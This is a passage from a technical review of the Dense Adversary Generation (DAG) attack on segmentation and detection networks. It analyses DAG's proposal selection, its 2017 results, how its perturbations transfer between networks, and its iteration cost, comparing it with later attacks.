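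Neither version rounds pixel values to the whole numbers that an ordinary 8-bit image file stores, and DAG's steps change most values by fractions. Rony and colleagues acknowledge that none of the attacks they compare, including their own, produces a valid 8-bit image. Saving the picture can therefore undo an attack that has only just succeeded. In the first toy problem, DAG stops at a change of (1.25, 1.25), which rounds to (1, 1) if the original values were whole numbers. After rounding, the margin of target 1 is 0.2, and the network labels it correctly again. PGD avoids the problem if it starts from the clean image and both its step and its limit are whole numbers of gray levels, such as 2/255 and 8/255.

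## Choosing which box proposals to attack

DAG needs a complete list of targets before its loop starts. For a segmentation network, the targets are all the pixels, so the work grows in proportion to image size. For a detector, the number of possible boxes grows with the square of the number of pixels, so DAG can attack only a tiny subset. The attack works only if the errors it causes spread to boxes outside that subset.

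### Why the detector's own proposals are not enough

Xie and colleagues found that attacking only the proposals the detector generates on the clean image was not enough, because the detector generates new proposals on the perturbed image and could still classify those correctly.

The proposals change because both stages of Faster R-CNN use the same feature map. A perturbation that changes the class scores also shifts the edges of the proposals and changes their objectness scores, which rate how likely each box is to contain an object of any kind. Even a small change can make non-maximum suppression keep a different box. Suppose two 100×100-pixel boxes cover the same dog, one 10 pixels to the right of the other, so their IoU is 90/110 = 0.82. On the clean image, their objectness scores are 0.95 and 0.94, so suppression at the usual IoU threshold of 0.70 keeps the first box and deletes the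 second. If the perturbation changes the scores to 0.92 and 0.93, suppression keeps the second box, which DAG never attacked.

Other researchers encountered the same problem. Bose and Aarabi (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Face Detectors using Neural Net based Constrained Optimization*, concluded that an attack has to fool all the proposals at once. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019) gives suppression as a reason detectors are hard to fool. If one candidate box no longer detects the object, suppression picks another to represent it.

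### Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90

To address this, Xie and colleagues attacked many more boxes. They raised the suppression threshold in the proposal stage from 0.70 to 0.90, so a box is removed only if it almost completely overlaps a higher-scoring one. This increased the average number of proposals per image from about 300 to about 3,000. In the dog example, both boxes are now kept, and DAG attacks them both.

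The threshold sets how closely the surviving boxes can be packed. Two 100×100 boxes offset sideways by $s$ pixels have an IoU of $(100-s)/(100+s)$, so both can survive suppression at a threshold of 0.70 only if they are at least about 18 pixels apart. At 0.90, about 5 pixels is enough.

The starting figure of 300 probably comes from Faster R-CNN's cap on the number of proposals that reach the classifier. An attacker who wants 3,000 targets would have to raise both that cap and the threshold. The attacker needs these looser settings only while computing the perturbation.

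Most of the 3,000 proposals cover background or fit an object badly, so DAG then filters them. It keeps a proposal if it meets two conditions:

- its IoU with the closest true object is above 0.1;
- the network's confidence in that object's class is above 0.1.

DAG gives the proposal that object's class as its true label. If the proposal meets both conditions for several objects, DAG uses the object with the highest IoU.

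Both limits are low. PASCAL VOC counts a detection as correct only if its IoU exceeds 0.5, but the detector's second stage moves each proposal before the final output, so a badly placed proposal can still become a correct detection. The low confidence limit similarly keeps proposals that are misclassified at first but could later be classified correctly. For example, a proposal with a probability of 0.15 for "dog" and 0.80 for "background" is classified as background, so it starts outside the active set. It stays on the list, and DAG will attack it if a later step makes "dog" its highest-scoring class.

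The filter can also mislabel a proposal. Suppose a box has an IoU of 0.4 with a dog and 0.15 with its owner, and the network gives it a probability of 0.3 for "dog" and 0.6 for "person". The box meets the conditions for both objects, and DAG labels it "dog", the object it overlaps more. Because the network classifies the box as "person", DAG treats the network as already fooled there, although the detector may be using the box to find the owner.

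The filter removes most of the proposals. In *Towards Generic and Controllable Attacks Against Object Detection* (2023), Li, Xu and colleagues ran DAG on a Faster R-CNN trained on COCO, a benchmark of everyday scenes. DAG started with an average of 115 targets per image. On aerial photographs, which contain many small objects, it started with 555.

### How errors reach neighbouring boxes

DAG guarantees errors only on the boxes in its list. Xie and colleagues expected the errors to spread to other boxes because, when the list is dense, most plausible object boxes are within a few pixels of an attacked one.

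To classify a proposal, the second stage of Faster R-CNN cuts the matching region out of the feature map and pools it to a fixed size. In the detectors that Xie and colleagues attacked, one cell of the map corresponds to 16 image pixels, and the detector rounds the edges of the region to whole cells. An edge shifted by 5 pixels still rounds to the same cell about two times in three, while an edge shifted by 18 pixels always rounds to a different one. Boxes 5 pixels apart therefore often give the classifier nearly the same input, and it makes nearly the same mistake on both.

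A proposal with nearly the same input as an attacked one may still be labelled correctly, because DAG drops a target as soon as its margin is negative. If an attacked proposal ends with a margin of −0.1, a neighbor whose margin is 0.2 higher is at 0.1 and still correctly labelled. A denser list of proposals makes these gaps smaller but does not eliminate them.

### What the 2017 test found

Xie and colleagues tested the idea on a small Faster R-CNN by computing perturbations at several suppression thresholds. The detector's mAP on the perturbed images fell as the threshold rose. The same trend held when they used the perturbations against a copy of the network trained on more data.

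Attacking more boxes slowed convergence. DAG runs until the network mislabels every target or the attack reaches its iteration cap, so a longer list of targets usually takes more iterations. Each iteration also takes more computation, because the second stage has to classify each extra box.

Slower convergence means more iterations, which can change the image more because DAG does not cap the size of the perturbation. Some of the drop in mAP may therefore come from a larger perturbation rather than from better coverage of the possible boxes. Separating the two effects would require a comparison at a fixed perturbation size.

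*Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors* (2019) also uses dense proposals because, as Xie and colleagues argued, the detector may pick new candidate boxes in the next iteration.

### More boxes or better boxes

Li and colleagues argue that the choice of boxes matters more than their number, because proposals cluster on some objects and leave others with few. Each active target counts equally in DAG's loss, so an object covered by 60 proposals initially has 20 times the weight of one covered by three. The active set partly corrects this, because the three remain in it after DAG has fooled the 60. But the steps DAG then takes to fool those three can undo some of its progress on the 60.

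Their own attack picks up to ten boxes per object, five with the highest IoU and five with the highest class scores. At each iteration it looks for the current boxes that best match the original ones, and attacks those. This deals with the shifting proposals directly, by following them. Li and colleagues compared this choice with two simpler ones, keeping the rest of their attack the same. The figures are mAP at an IoU of 0.5, in percent:

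| Boxes attacked | Faster R-CNN, everyday scenes | Oriented R-CNN, aerial photographs |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 51.0 | 83.3 |
| All proposals, about 2,000 | 3.1 | 5.7 |
| Only the final detections | 3.2 | 9.8 |
| Up to ten per object, tracked | 1.5 | 4.0 |

Attacking the selected boxes worked best on both detectors. Attacking only the final detections did worst, by a wide margin on the aerial photographs, which fits the argument that a short list lets other boxes replace the attacked ones. But the differences on everyday scenes are small, and all the variants use Li and colleagues' loss, so the table does not show how much DAG itself would gain from a better list.

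Bose and Aarabi filtered the proposals more strictly. They trained a network to generate perturbations against a face detector, and kept only proposals with a confidence above 70% because they found that low-confidence ones gave a poor training signal. The attack still worked: the detector found 597 of 600 faces without it and 3 with it. However, the test images were cropped portraits with a single class of object, which are an easy case.

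### What the design leaves out

A detector is trained with three losses, which measure errors in whether a box contains an object, where the box's edges lie and which class the object belongs to. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) restates several attacks in terms of these losses, and DAG uses only the class loss. If a well-placed box around a dog is labelled as another class, it counts against mAP as both a missed dog and a false detection of the other class. If it is labelled "background", the dog goes undetected.

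Other attacks on two-stage detectors use more of the network's losses than DAG does. *Robust Adversarial Perturbation on Deep Proposal-based Models* (2018) selects proposals with the same kind of IoU and confidence limits as DAG, but lowers their objectness scores and distorts their shapes. With only a class loss, Li and colleagues' own attack left their Faster R-CNN with an mAP of 10.2%. Adding a loss on box shape lowered this to 4.4%, and adding one on position lowered it to 2.4%. DAG uses only a class loss and still left the same detector at 3.3%.

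The other limitation, according to Chow and colleagues, is that DAG applies directly only to two-stage detectors, because it has to manipulate the proposal stage to get its long list of boxes. Yahn, Tekin and colleagues (2025) agree in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*. Attackers have used DAG against other kinds of detectors only as a transfer attack.

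However, this restriction comes from how DAG selects its targets. The loss needs only a list of candidates, each with a vector of class scores, and other detectors also produce these.

### Stand-ins for proposals in other detectors

One-stage detectors such as SSD directly classify a fixed set of default boxes, also called anchors, as *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection* (2021) describes. These anchors are the natural substitute for proposals. The perturbation cannot add anchors to the set, but it can raise the score of one that the attacker left out, and non-maximum suppression may then select it. An attacker could use DAG's two conditions to pick the relevant anchors from the thousands available.

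Some newer one-stage detectors have no anchors. CenterNet, for example, outputs a heatmap for each class, in which a high value marks the center of an object. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Category-wise Attack*, changed the class of every detected center point and found that CenterNet still detected the objects. They say that something similar happened with DAG. (They also describe DAG as attacking one object at a time, which is wrong, since its loss sums over all the targets.)

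*Attacking Important Pixels for Anchor-free Detectors* (2023), by Xie, Hu and colleagues, who did not develop DAG, describes two ways a detector can still find an object after its original center point has been attacked. Sometimes a neighboring point produced almost the same box. In other cases, new centers appeared in the upper and lower halves of a person, and the detector labelled each half "person". Nearly all these replacement points had scored just below the detection threshold on the clean image. The attack therefore uses a lower threshold and targets every point above it, much as DAG uses a lower threshold for proposals.

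Detection transformers need a different substitute. DETR, the first of them, makes a fixed number of predictions per image. Each prediction comes from a learned vector called a query and consists of a box and class scores, including one for "no object". Training matches each true object to exactly one query, so the detector needs no non-maximum suppression. In *Corrupting Attention*, Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) conclude that transformers lack the proposals, anchors and dense objectness scores that older attacks exploit. Perturbations transferred from DAG have a limited effect on them. In figures that Yahn and colleagues collected from earlier work, DETR's mAP on COCO, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, fell from 42.1% to 28.6%.

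Queries can serve as proposals, though. Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*, applied PGD and a logit-difference attack directly to DETR's class scores and found it about as vulnerable as conventional detectors. Yahn and colleagues target the detector's confident predictions on the clean image, attacking both classes and boxes. This brought DETR down to 4.1%. In principle, DAG's loss and loop would work on queries unchanged, but the old problem could return if a query that had predicted "no object" began to detect the dog.

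Jayasundara and colleagues don't use class scores. They run the clean image once, find the feature-map cells inside confidently detected boxes, and disrupt the attention weights that determine which other cells each of those cells draws information from. With the same perturbation limit and number of iterations as Yahn and colleagues, they reduced DETR's mAP to 0.97%.

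## What DAG did to the networks it was tested on

Xie and colleagues ran DAG in 2017 against eight networks, four for segmentation and four for detection. Each network computes its features with a backbone, a set of layers taken from an image classifier. The segmentation networks were FCNs, the design of Long and colleagues, with either AlexNet or the deeper 16-layer VGG as the backbone. The detectors were Faster R-CNNs with either VGG or the smaller ZFNet. Each combination came in two versions that differed only in their training images.

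The segmentation test used 736 validation images from PASCAL VOC, and the detection test used the 4,952 test images of PASCAL VOC 2007. Xie and colleagues computed a separate perturbation for each image and network, then compared the network's accuracy on the original and perturbed images. The scores below are percentages, mIoU for the FCNs and mAP for the detectors.

| Network | Training images | Clean | After DAG | Shuffled perturbation | Perceptibility |
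|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN, AlexNet | 9,610 | 48.04 | 3.98 | 48.04 | 0.0026 |
| FCN, AlexNet | 10,582 | 48.92 | 3.98 | 48.91 | 0.0025 |
| FCN, VGG | 9,610 | 65.49 | 4.09 | 65.47 | 0.0029 |
| FCN, VGG | 10,582 | 67.09 | 4.18 | 67.08 | 0.0030 |
| Faster R-CNN, ZFNet | VOC 2007 | 58.70 | 3.61 | 58.33 | 0.0024 |
| Faster R-CNN, ZFNet | VOC 2007 and 2012 | 61.07 | 1.95 | 60.94 | 0.0027 |
| Faster R-CNN, VGG | VOC 2007 | 69.14 | 5.92 | 68.68 | 0.0015 |
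| Faster R-CNN, VGG | VOC 2007 and 2012 | 72.07 | 3.36 | 71.97 | 0.0017 |

The FCNs' remaining 4% mIoU probably comes almost entirely from the background class, which DAG does not attack. A network with an IoU of 86% on background and zero on all 20 object classes would have an mIoU of 4.10%, almost the same as the first VGG network's 4.09%.

These low scores follow largely from DAG's stopping rule. Because DAG doesn't limit the size of the perturbation, a robust network and a fragile one can both end up near 4%. The detection scores are more informative because DAG guarantees errors only on the boxes in its list. An mAP below 6% means the errors spread to the boxes the detectors proposed on the perturbed images.

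Xie and colleagues also observed that detectors trained on more data often lost more accuracy. They based this on two pairs of detectors, and in both pairs the perturbations against the detector with more training data were also about 13% larger, which may have caused the extra loss.

### Shuffling the perturbation

To test whether the size of the perturbation alone caused the damage, Xie and colleagues randomly reordered the rows and columns of each perturbation and added the result to the image. Shuffling keeps every value, so the perturbation has the same ℓ∞ and Euclidean norms. They averaged the scores over three random shuffles, and no network lost more than half a percentage point.

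After shuffling, each value of the perturbation lines up with an unrelated gradient entry, so the values' effects on a margin mostly cancel, as they do for random noise.

The control rules out size as the explanation, but it does not separate the effect of the perturbation's pattern from that of its position, because shuffling both destroys the fine texture and moves the changes away from the objects they were meant for. Shifting an intact perturbation sideways, or adding it to a different photograph, would have tested position alone.

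### How faint the changes were

The last column of the table gives a measure that Xie and colleagues call perceptibility:

$$p = \left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert r_k\rVert_2^2\right)^{1/2}$$

Here $K$ is the number of pixels, and $r_k$ holds the changes to the red, green and blue values of pixel $k$, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. The measure is a root mean square, averaged over the test images. Dividing it by √3, for the three colors, and multiplying by 255 converts it to gray levels on the 0–255 scale. The values from 0.0015 to 0.0030 correspond to a typical change of 0.22 to 0.44 gray levels.

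That is very little. A perturbation that moved every value by 8/255, a common limit for PGD, would have a $p$ of 0.054, which is 18 to 36 times as much. But because $p$ is an average, it can be small even when there are large local changes. If one value in a thousand moves by 10 gray levels and the rest stay the same, $p$ is only 0.0021.

The typical change is also smaller than half a gray level, so saving the images in 8-bit form would erase much of the perturbation. The accuracy scores may therefore overstate the damage that would remain after saving.

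### Transfer to other networks

Xie and colleagues then added perturbations computed on one network to the images shown to another. The damage depended mainly on how similar the two networks were. In the table, "2007" and "2007+2012" are the detectors' training sets, and DeepLab is a segmentation network that uses spread-out filters to take in more of the image at once.

| Perturbation from | Network attacked | What the two share | Clean | Attacked |
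|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ZFNet, 2007+2012 | Faster R-CNN, ZFNet, 2007 | whole architecture | 58.70 | 13.14 |
| Faster R-CNN, VGG, 2007+2012 | Faster R-CNN, VGG, 2007 | whole architecture | 69.14 | 31.84 |
| Faster R-CNN, ZFNet, 2007 | Faster R-CNN, VGG, 2007 | task only | 69.14 | 66.01 |
| FCN, VGG | DeepLab, VGG | backbone and task | 70.72 | 45.16 |
| FCN, VGG | DeepLab, ResNet-101 | task only | 76.11 | 73.98 |
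| FCN, VGG | Faster R-CNN, VGG, 2007 | backbone only | 68.88 | 56.33 |
| Faster R-CNN, VGG, 2007 | FCN, VGG | backbone only | 54.87 | 43.06 |

The perturbations kept much of their effect when transferred between two networks of the same architecture, and overlapping training sets did not fully explain this. When Xie and colleagues repeated the test with two ZFNet detectors that shared no training images, each detector's perturbations still cut the other's mAP roughly in half, from 56.03% to 25.40% in one case and from 58.70% to 30.41% in the other.

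Perturbations made for one network had almost no effect on networks with a different architecture. The exception was that those made for the VGG-based FCN also worked on the VGG-based DeepLab, which has the same backbone. The same perturbations lowered the score of DeepLab with ResNet-101, a much deeper backbone of a different design, by only about two points.

The last two rows of the table compare networks that do different tasks. Xie and colleagues tested them on 687 pictures that none of the networks had been trained on, which is why the clean scores differ from those above. A perturbation computed to fool a segmentation network lowered the VGG detector's score by more than 12 points. A perturbation computed on the ZFNet detector lowered it by about 2, so sharing a backbone mattered more than sharing a task.

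Xie and colleagues concluded that adversarial perturbations are closely tied to network architecture. Shared initial weights may also contribute, because developers usually fine-tuned such networks from a published ImageNet classifier, so two VGG-based networks often had the same starting weights as well as the same layers. Testing the two explanations separately would require networks with identical backbones trained from different random weights.

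### Adding perturbations together

If a perturbation barely affects networks of a different design, an attacker can add several together without them interfering with each other. Xie and colleagues assume that the perturbations for different architectures are roughly orthogonal, meaning at right angles when each is treated as one long list of numbers. Suppose a cat pixel has a margin of 2 on network A. A's own perturbation lowers the margin by 2.5, and B's raises it by 0.1. Together they leave a margin of −0.4, so A is still wrong, and the same reasoning holds for B.

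The results fit this picture. The sum of the perturbations from the ZFNet and VGG detectors trained on VOC 2007 left those detectors with mAPs of 3.98% and 7.00%, close to the 3.61% and 5.92% that each one's own perturbation had left. The sizes fit too. For a sum of four perturbations, from two detectors and two FCNs, $p$ was 0.0040. Four perturbations at right angles, with the sizes in the first table, would combine to about 0.0048, and four pointing the same way to 0.0094. (The averages come from different sets of images, so the match can only be rough.)

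The right angles between the perturbations explain why their sum still works on the networks that contributed to it, but not why it also does more damage to a network that did not. That happens because each perturbation has a small harmful effect on the unseen network, and the small effects add up.

Perturbations made for other detectors also lowered the accuracy of R-FCN, another detector that classifies region proposals. The version with a ResNet-50 backbone scored 76.40% on clean images. The perturbations from the ZFNet and VGG detectors trained on both datasets lowered its score by 4.1 and 5.9 points separately, and by 12.5 points when added together. When the summed perturbation was shuffled, the score was 76.23%.

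For the black-box test, in which the attacker knows nothing about the network under attack, Xie and colleagues used R-FCN with ResNet-101. The four summed perturbations lowered its mAP from 80.20% to 64.52%, whereas the best single one lowered it only to 73.86%. This result is the weakest evidence in the paper because it rests on 110 images, about five or six for each of the 20 classes, so a few detections can shift a class's average precision a lot. On the full set of 4,952 images, a sum of two perturbations reduced the same network's mAP from 78.06% to 67.25%. In both tests, the unseen network kept more than four fifths of its original mAP.

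### Limits of the 2017 experiments

The backbones date from 2012 to 2015, and Xie and colleagues attacked no networks hardened by adversarial training. The results therefore give little evidence of how well DAG would work against a network built to resist it. They also don't show how DAG compares with other attacks, because the experiments compare it only with the shuffled perturbation.

DAG reduced one FCN's accuracy to 4.09% with an average $p$ of 0.0029. Because DAG sets no limit on the perturbation, this result doesn't give the network's accuracy at a fixed limit, which researchers usually need to compare the robustness of two networks.

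### Transfer between newer segmentation networks

Later transfer experiments do limit the size of the perturbation. In *SegTrans*, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2025) computed perturbations on one segmentation network and tested them on others, with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. Their networks combined four designs with three backbones. PGD perturbations from an FCN with ResNet-50 lowered a newer DeepLab with ResNet-101 from 75.62% to 37.69% mIoU on PASCAL VOC. DAG lowered a ResNet-101 DeepLab by only two points, but its perturbations were much fainter. The image quality figures that Song and colleagues report for PGD convert to a $p$ of about 0.023, roughly eight times DAG's values for segmentation.

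Their own method, SegTrans, blacks out most of the image, keeping 16 random squares, and computes the gradient from what is left. It does this five times per iteration, with different squares each time. This is meant to stop the perturbation from relying on the surrounding context that the first network uses. With the same pair of networks, it left the DeepLab at 13.02%. Part of the gain probably comes from larger perturbations, which were more than twice the size of PGD's by the same conversion, though within the same ℓ∞ limit.

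How well an attack transfers still depends on the target network's backbone. Song and colleagues computed SegTrans perturbations on the ResNet-50 FCN and applied them to PSPNet, a network that pools features at several scales. PSPNet's mIoU fell to 1.7% with a ResNet-50 backbone, 13.9% with ResNet-101, and 16.4% with MobileNet, a small backbone for phones.

Transfer was far weaker in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (Yu, Xu and Ghamisi, 2026), which tested six networks that compare two satellite images of the same place and label what has changed. PGD with a limit of 2/255 removed on average 88% of a network's score when it used that network's own gradients, but only 4.4% when the perturbations came from another network. The largest loss from transfer, 26.6%, was between two networks with the same backbone. Yu and colleagues warn that the low average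 does not show that the networks are secure, because they did not try methods designed to improve transfer.

*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that perturbations transfer between detectors and segmentation networks of similar architecture, and even between backbones of the same type but different depth. Similarly, according to Jayasundara and colleagues, Nazeri and colleagues found that perturbations transfer readily between variants of DETR, a detection transformer, but much less well to Faster R-CNN.

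*Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Shekhar, Devkota and colleagues, 2025) tested visible patches, which an attacker could print and place in a scene. The study trained a 200×200-pixel patch on each of seven networks, using a loss that, like DAG's, counts only the pixels the network still labels correctly. The patch for SegFormer, a transformer, lowered that network's mIoU on Cityscapes from 81% to 45% but hardly changed any other network's score. Even the three sizes of one design, PIDNet, were unaffected by each other's patches, which is evidence against the idea that a similar architecture is enough for an attack to transfer. But these patches lowered the mIoU of the PIDNets they were trained on by only 9 to 13 points, so there was less damage to transfer.

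With another kind of patch, *SwitchPatch* (2025) does find that attacks transfer better within a family of networks. Its attacks succeeded 47–60% of the time when transferred between SegFormer and SETR, both transformers, and 19–39% of the time between either of them and the convolutional DeepLabV3.

The strongest recent transfer is between successive versions of one model. SAM3 segments everything in an image that matches a short text phrase, and SAM3.1 is its successor. Wang, Zhang and Yang (*Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation*, 2026) trained a single perturbation on SAM3 for use on any image, with a limit of 8/255. Without further tuning, it lowered SAM3.1's average precision for masks from 45.75% to 13.66%, a relative loss of 70%, compared with 68% on SAM3.

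Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation*, also found that their attack transferred among SAM3, SAM3.1 and a smaller model distilled from the family. They caution that it targets the part of SAM3 that decides whether a named object is present, and may not work on conventional segmentation networks, which have no such part.

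## Why DAG takes many iterations, and what they cost

Later papers often state that DAG needs 150 to 200 iterations per image. Those numbers are the caps at which DAG gives up, 150 for detection and 200 for segmentation. The average run in the 2017 experiments was much shorter:

| Network | Average iterations | Cap |
|---|---|---|
| FCN, AlexNet | 31.78 | 200 |
| FCN, VGG | 54.02 | 200 |
| Faster R-CNN, ZFNet | 47.05 | 150 |
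| Faster R-CNN, VGG | 41.42 | 150 |

The confusion over the number of iterations started with the original 2017 paper. Xie and colleagues write in the introduction that DAG often finishes after "a reasonable number of, say, 150 to 200, iterations", and they give the averages only in the caption of a graph. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Image and Video Object Detection* (Wei, Liang and colleagues, 2018) repeated the range, although DAG stopped after 1, 81, 133 and 41 iterations on the four photographs it shows. Wiyatno and colleagues describe a fixed 200 or 150 iterations, although the loop can stop early. Gu and colleagues cite the 2017 paper for the claim that fooling a segmentation network takes more than 100 iterations.

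Fewer than 1% of images reached the iteration cap, so they add at most 2 iterations to the segmentation averages and 1.5 to the detection averages.

Other researchers got similar counts when they ran DAG. On newer segmentation networks, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, Rony and colleagues needed 62 backward passes on average with a step of 0.003 and 154 with a step of 0.001. DAG's original step of 0.5 gray levels is 0.002 on this scale. Chow and colleagues report more than 30 iterations on a Faster R-CNN. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, cite a 2020 test by Xu, Zhu and Wang in which DAG queried the detector 50 to 100 times.

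Even a few dozen iterations is a lot more than PGD needs to do similar damage. Gu and colleagues ran ten iterations of PGD with a limit of 8/255 against undefended PSPNets, and the mIoU fell from 76.64% to 5.21% on PASCAL VOC and from 73.98% to 0.96% on Cityscapes. PGD moved every pixel value by 2.55 gray levels per step, about five times the most that DAG allows for any value, and it did not have to continue until nearly all the pixels were wrong, as DAG does. Much of DAG's iteration count must therefore come from its small steps and its stopping condition.

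### Short steps and a winding path

The simplest cause is the step size. If no pixel value can change by more than 0.5 gray levels per iteration, a change of 10 levels takes at least 20 iterations.

The cap on the step accounts for at most a quarter of the iterations in the results from Rony and colleagues. In 62 steps of 0.003, a pixel value could move by 47 gray levels, but the median ℓ∞ norm on undefended networks was only about 4 to 11. A value that took the full step in the same direction every time would cover that distance in 6 to 15 iterations.

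Step size still matters, because the attack's path is much longer than the distance between its start and end points. With a step one third as long, DAG needed 2.5 times as many iterations. The longest possible movements in each iteration add up to 47 gray levels for the longer step and 39 for the shorter one. The path is roughly the same length either way, and the attack ends 4 to 11 levels from where it started.

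Two things can make the path so much longer than the distance. The largest gradient entry may belong to a different pixel value from one iteration to the next, so no single value gets the full step every time. Values can also move up in one iteration and down in another. The published averages don't show how much each of these contributes.

### What a smaller step buys

Shorter steps could give a smaller perturbation, because DAG overshoots less when it stops. But across the seven undefended networks that Rony and colleagues tested, cutting the step from 0.003 to 0.001 reduced the median ℓ∞ norm by only 3% to 8% and more than doubled the run time.

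The smaller step also made the attack less reliable. On SegFormer MiT-B3, the larger of two transformers that Rony and colleagues attacked on Cityscapes, it lowered the median norm from 8.83 to 8.59 gray levels but raised the mean from 9.02 to 53.65, because they count a failed attack as a norm of 255. If the successful attacks averaged about 9, the attack must have failed on roughly 18% of the images.

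A limit on how far the attack could change each pixel value cannot explain those failures. Over the maximum of 500 iterations, steps of 0.001 can change a pixel value by 127 gray levels, more than ten times what a typical success required. On these images, the attack's steps must have largely undone one another or made too little progress on the remaining pixels.

### Most pixel values hardly move

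DAG scales each step to its largest gradient entry, so a few large entries can make the step tiny for the rest of the image.

The 2017 results suggest that this happened in practice. Against the VGG-based FCN, DAG took 54 iterations on average, enough to move a value by 27 gray levels. But Xie and colleagues report a perceptibility of 0.0029, which corresponds to a typical change of 0.43 levels from the starting value, less than one full step.

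Since the net change was so small, most values must have moved in steps far shorter than 0.5, unless the steps cancelled much more systematically than chance would predict. If every value had moved up or down at random by the full 0.5 in each iteration, the typical net change would have been 0.5 × √54, or about 3.7 gray levels, almost nine times the measured change.

Measurements by Chow and colleagues support this. They attacked one Faster R-CNN with both DAG and their own attack, TOG, which takes sign steps within a limit of 8/255. The largest change to any value was 0.024 for DAG and 0.031 for TOG, but the Euclidean length of DAG's perturbation was only about a thirtieth of TOG's. DAG changed 49% of the pixels, and TOG changed 98%.

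These figures show that DAG changes the image unevenly, but the effect on the number of iterations is an inference. A step that barely changes most of the image lowers the margins only a little, so the attack should need more steps. TOG finished in 10 iterations, but it also uses a different loss and a fixed budget. A test of the inference would change only the rescaling in DAG and count the iterations again.

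### One perturbation for many targets

Conflicts between targets that share one perturbation should also increase the number of iterations, but this effect is hard to measure. The best evidence comes from a comparison that Rony and colleagues made for another purpose.

Rony and colleagues ran DAG on the same networks and images with two different goals. The untargeted version had to give 99% of the pixels any wrong label, while the targeted version had to give 99% of the pixels a specific label they had chosen. Each iteration takes about the same time in both versions, so run time is a good proxy for the number of iterations.

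On PASCAL VOC, the chosen label was "background" for every pixel. Background is already the most common class there, so relatively few labels had to change. DAG took about a third as long as it did for the untargeted goal. It needed 0.8 seconds per image instead of 2.1 on a DeepLabV3+ with a ResNet-50 backbone, and 1.9 instead of 6.0 on an FCN with an HRNet backbone.

On Cityscapes, the chosen labels formed a typical street, with road at the bottom and buildings and sky above. Many pixels had to change, each to one particular class. This took longer than the untargeted goal on all five networks. On DeepLabV3+ with ResNet-50, it took 47.6 seconds instead of 19.5. The goal for the labels affects the number of iterations, even when the images and the network stay the same.

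The number of pixels seems to matter much less. At the sizes that Rony and colleagues used, a Cityscapes image has about six times as many pixels as a typical VOC image. Untargeted DAG on DeepLabV3+ took 9.3 times as long on Cityscapes, mostly because each iteration took longer. Their own attack, which always runs for 500 iterations, took 5.8 times as long, so DAG needed about 1.6 times as many iterations on Cityscapes. For the HRNet, the same calculation gives about 1.1 times as many. The comparison is rough, because the networks for the two datasets were also trained on different images and classes.

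### Targets that become correct again

Relapses are another plausible cause, as in the worked example with two targets, where a single relapse cost DAG an extra iteration.

Gu and colleagues attribute the weakness of attacks that ignore misclassified pixels to relapses, but they compared the attacks only by the mIoU that remained afterward and did not count the pixels that relapsed. Their attacks also used sign steps, which disturb the dropped pixels more than DAG's proportional steps do. Any estimate of how many iterations relapses add to DAG therefore still rests on reasoning rather than measurement.

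### The last few pixels

Xie and colleagues found that the number of active targets fell steeply in the early iterations. The targets that remain are those the early iterations did not fool, so each further iteration tends to fool fewer.

A simple model shows how many iterations such a tail can add. Suppose that each iteration fools 10% of the pixels that are still correct, and that fooled pixels stay fooled. Starting from 100,000 correct pixels, the attack takes 44 iterations to fool 99% of them and another 66 to fool the last 1%, for a total of 110.

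With 2.1 million pixels, as in a Cityscapes image, the attack still takes 44 iterations to reach 99%, but 139 to finish. In this model, the number of iterations under the 99% rule does not depend on image size. Rony and colleagues used this rule, so the model is at least compatible with the small increases of 1.1 and 1.6 times estimated above.

The 10% is arbitrary, and real attacks don't make such steady progress. Relapses would make the tail longer. Still, the model shows why an iteration count means little without its stopping rule. The released code stops at 99%. If the 2017 experiments stopped there too, the averages of 32 to 54 iterations would have been higher under the paper's rule.

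### More proposals in detection

For detectors, the length of the proposal list also matters, since Xie and colleagues measured slower convergence with more proposals.

"Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection" also concludes that detectors are harder to attack than segmentation networks, and suggests that this is because there are many more possible boxes. Its average iteration counts give this conclusion little support. Of the four networks, the FCN with the AlexNet backbone took the fewest iterations to fool, at 32, but the FCN with VGG took the most, at 54. The Faster R-CNN with the same VGG backbone took only 41.

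DAG stops when it has fooled the boxes on its list, so other possible boxes don't affect when the loop ends. In Li and colleagues' test on everyday scenes, the list had only about 115 boxes per image, far fewer than the number of pixels.

### Seconds per image

Rony and colleagues timed the attacks on Nvidia A100 GPUs. The table gives the average seconds per image for the untargeted goal. The last column shows their own attack, which always runs for the full 500 iterations.

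| Dataset | Network | DAG, step 0.003 | DAG, step 0.001 | 500-iteration attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | DeepLabV3+, ResNet-50 | 2.1 | 4.8 | 28.1 |
| VOC | DeepLabV3+, ResNet-101 | 5.2 | 12.9 | 36.1 |
| VOC | FCN, HRNet | 6.0 | 14.8 | 43.4 |
| VOC | DeepLabV3, adversarially trained | 7.0 | 12.7 | 28 |
| Cityscapes | DeepLabV3+, ResNet-50 | 19.5 | 45.5 | 161.9 |
| Cityscapes | FCN, HRNet | 14.4 | 37.3 | 96.8 |
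| Cityscapes | SegFormer MiT-B0 | 9.2 | 23.4 | 77.6 |
| Cityscapes | SegFormer MiT-B3 | 49.2 | 107.3 | 176.3 |
| Cityscapes | DeepLabV3, adversarially trained | 22.4 | 44.7 | 69.8 |

With the longer step, DAG took 7% to 32% as long as the 500-iteration attack. If an iteration takes the same time in both attacks, this corresponds to about 37 iterations for DeepLabV3+ with ResNet-50 on VOC and 160 for the adversarially trained network on Cityscapes. These counts are approximate because the experiments shared a computing cluster with other jobs and the 500-iteration attack does some extra work at each step.

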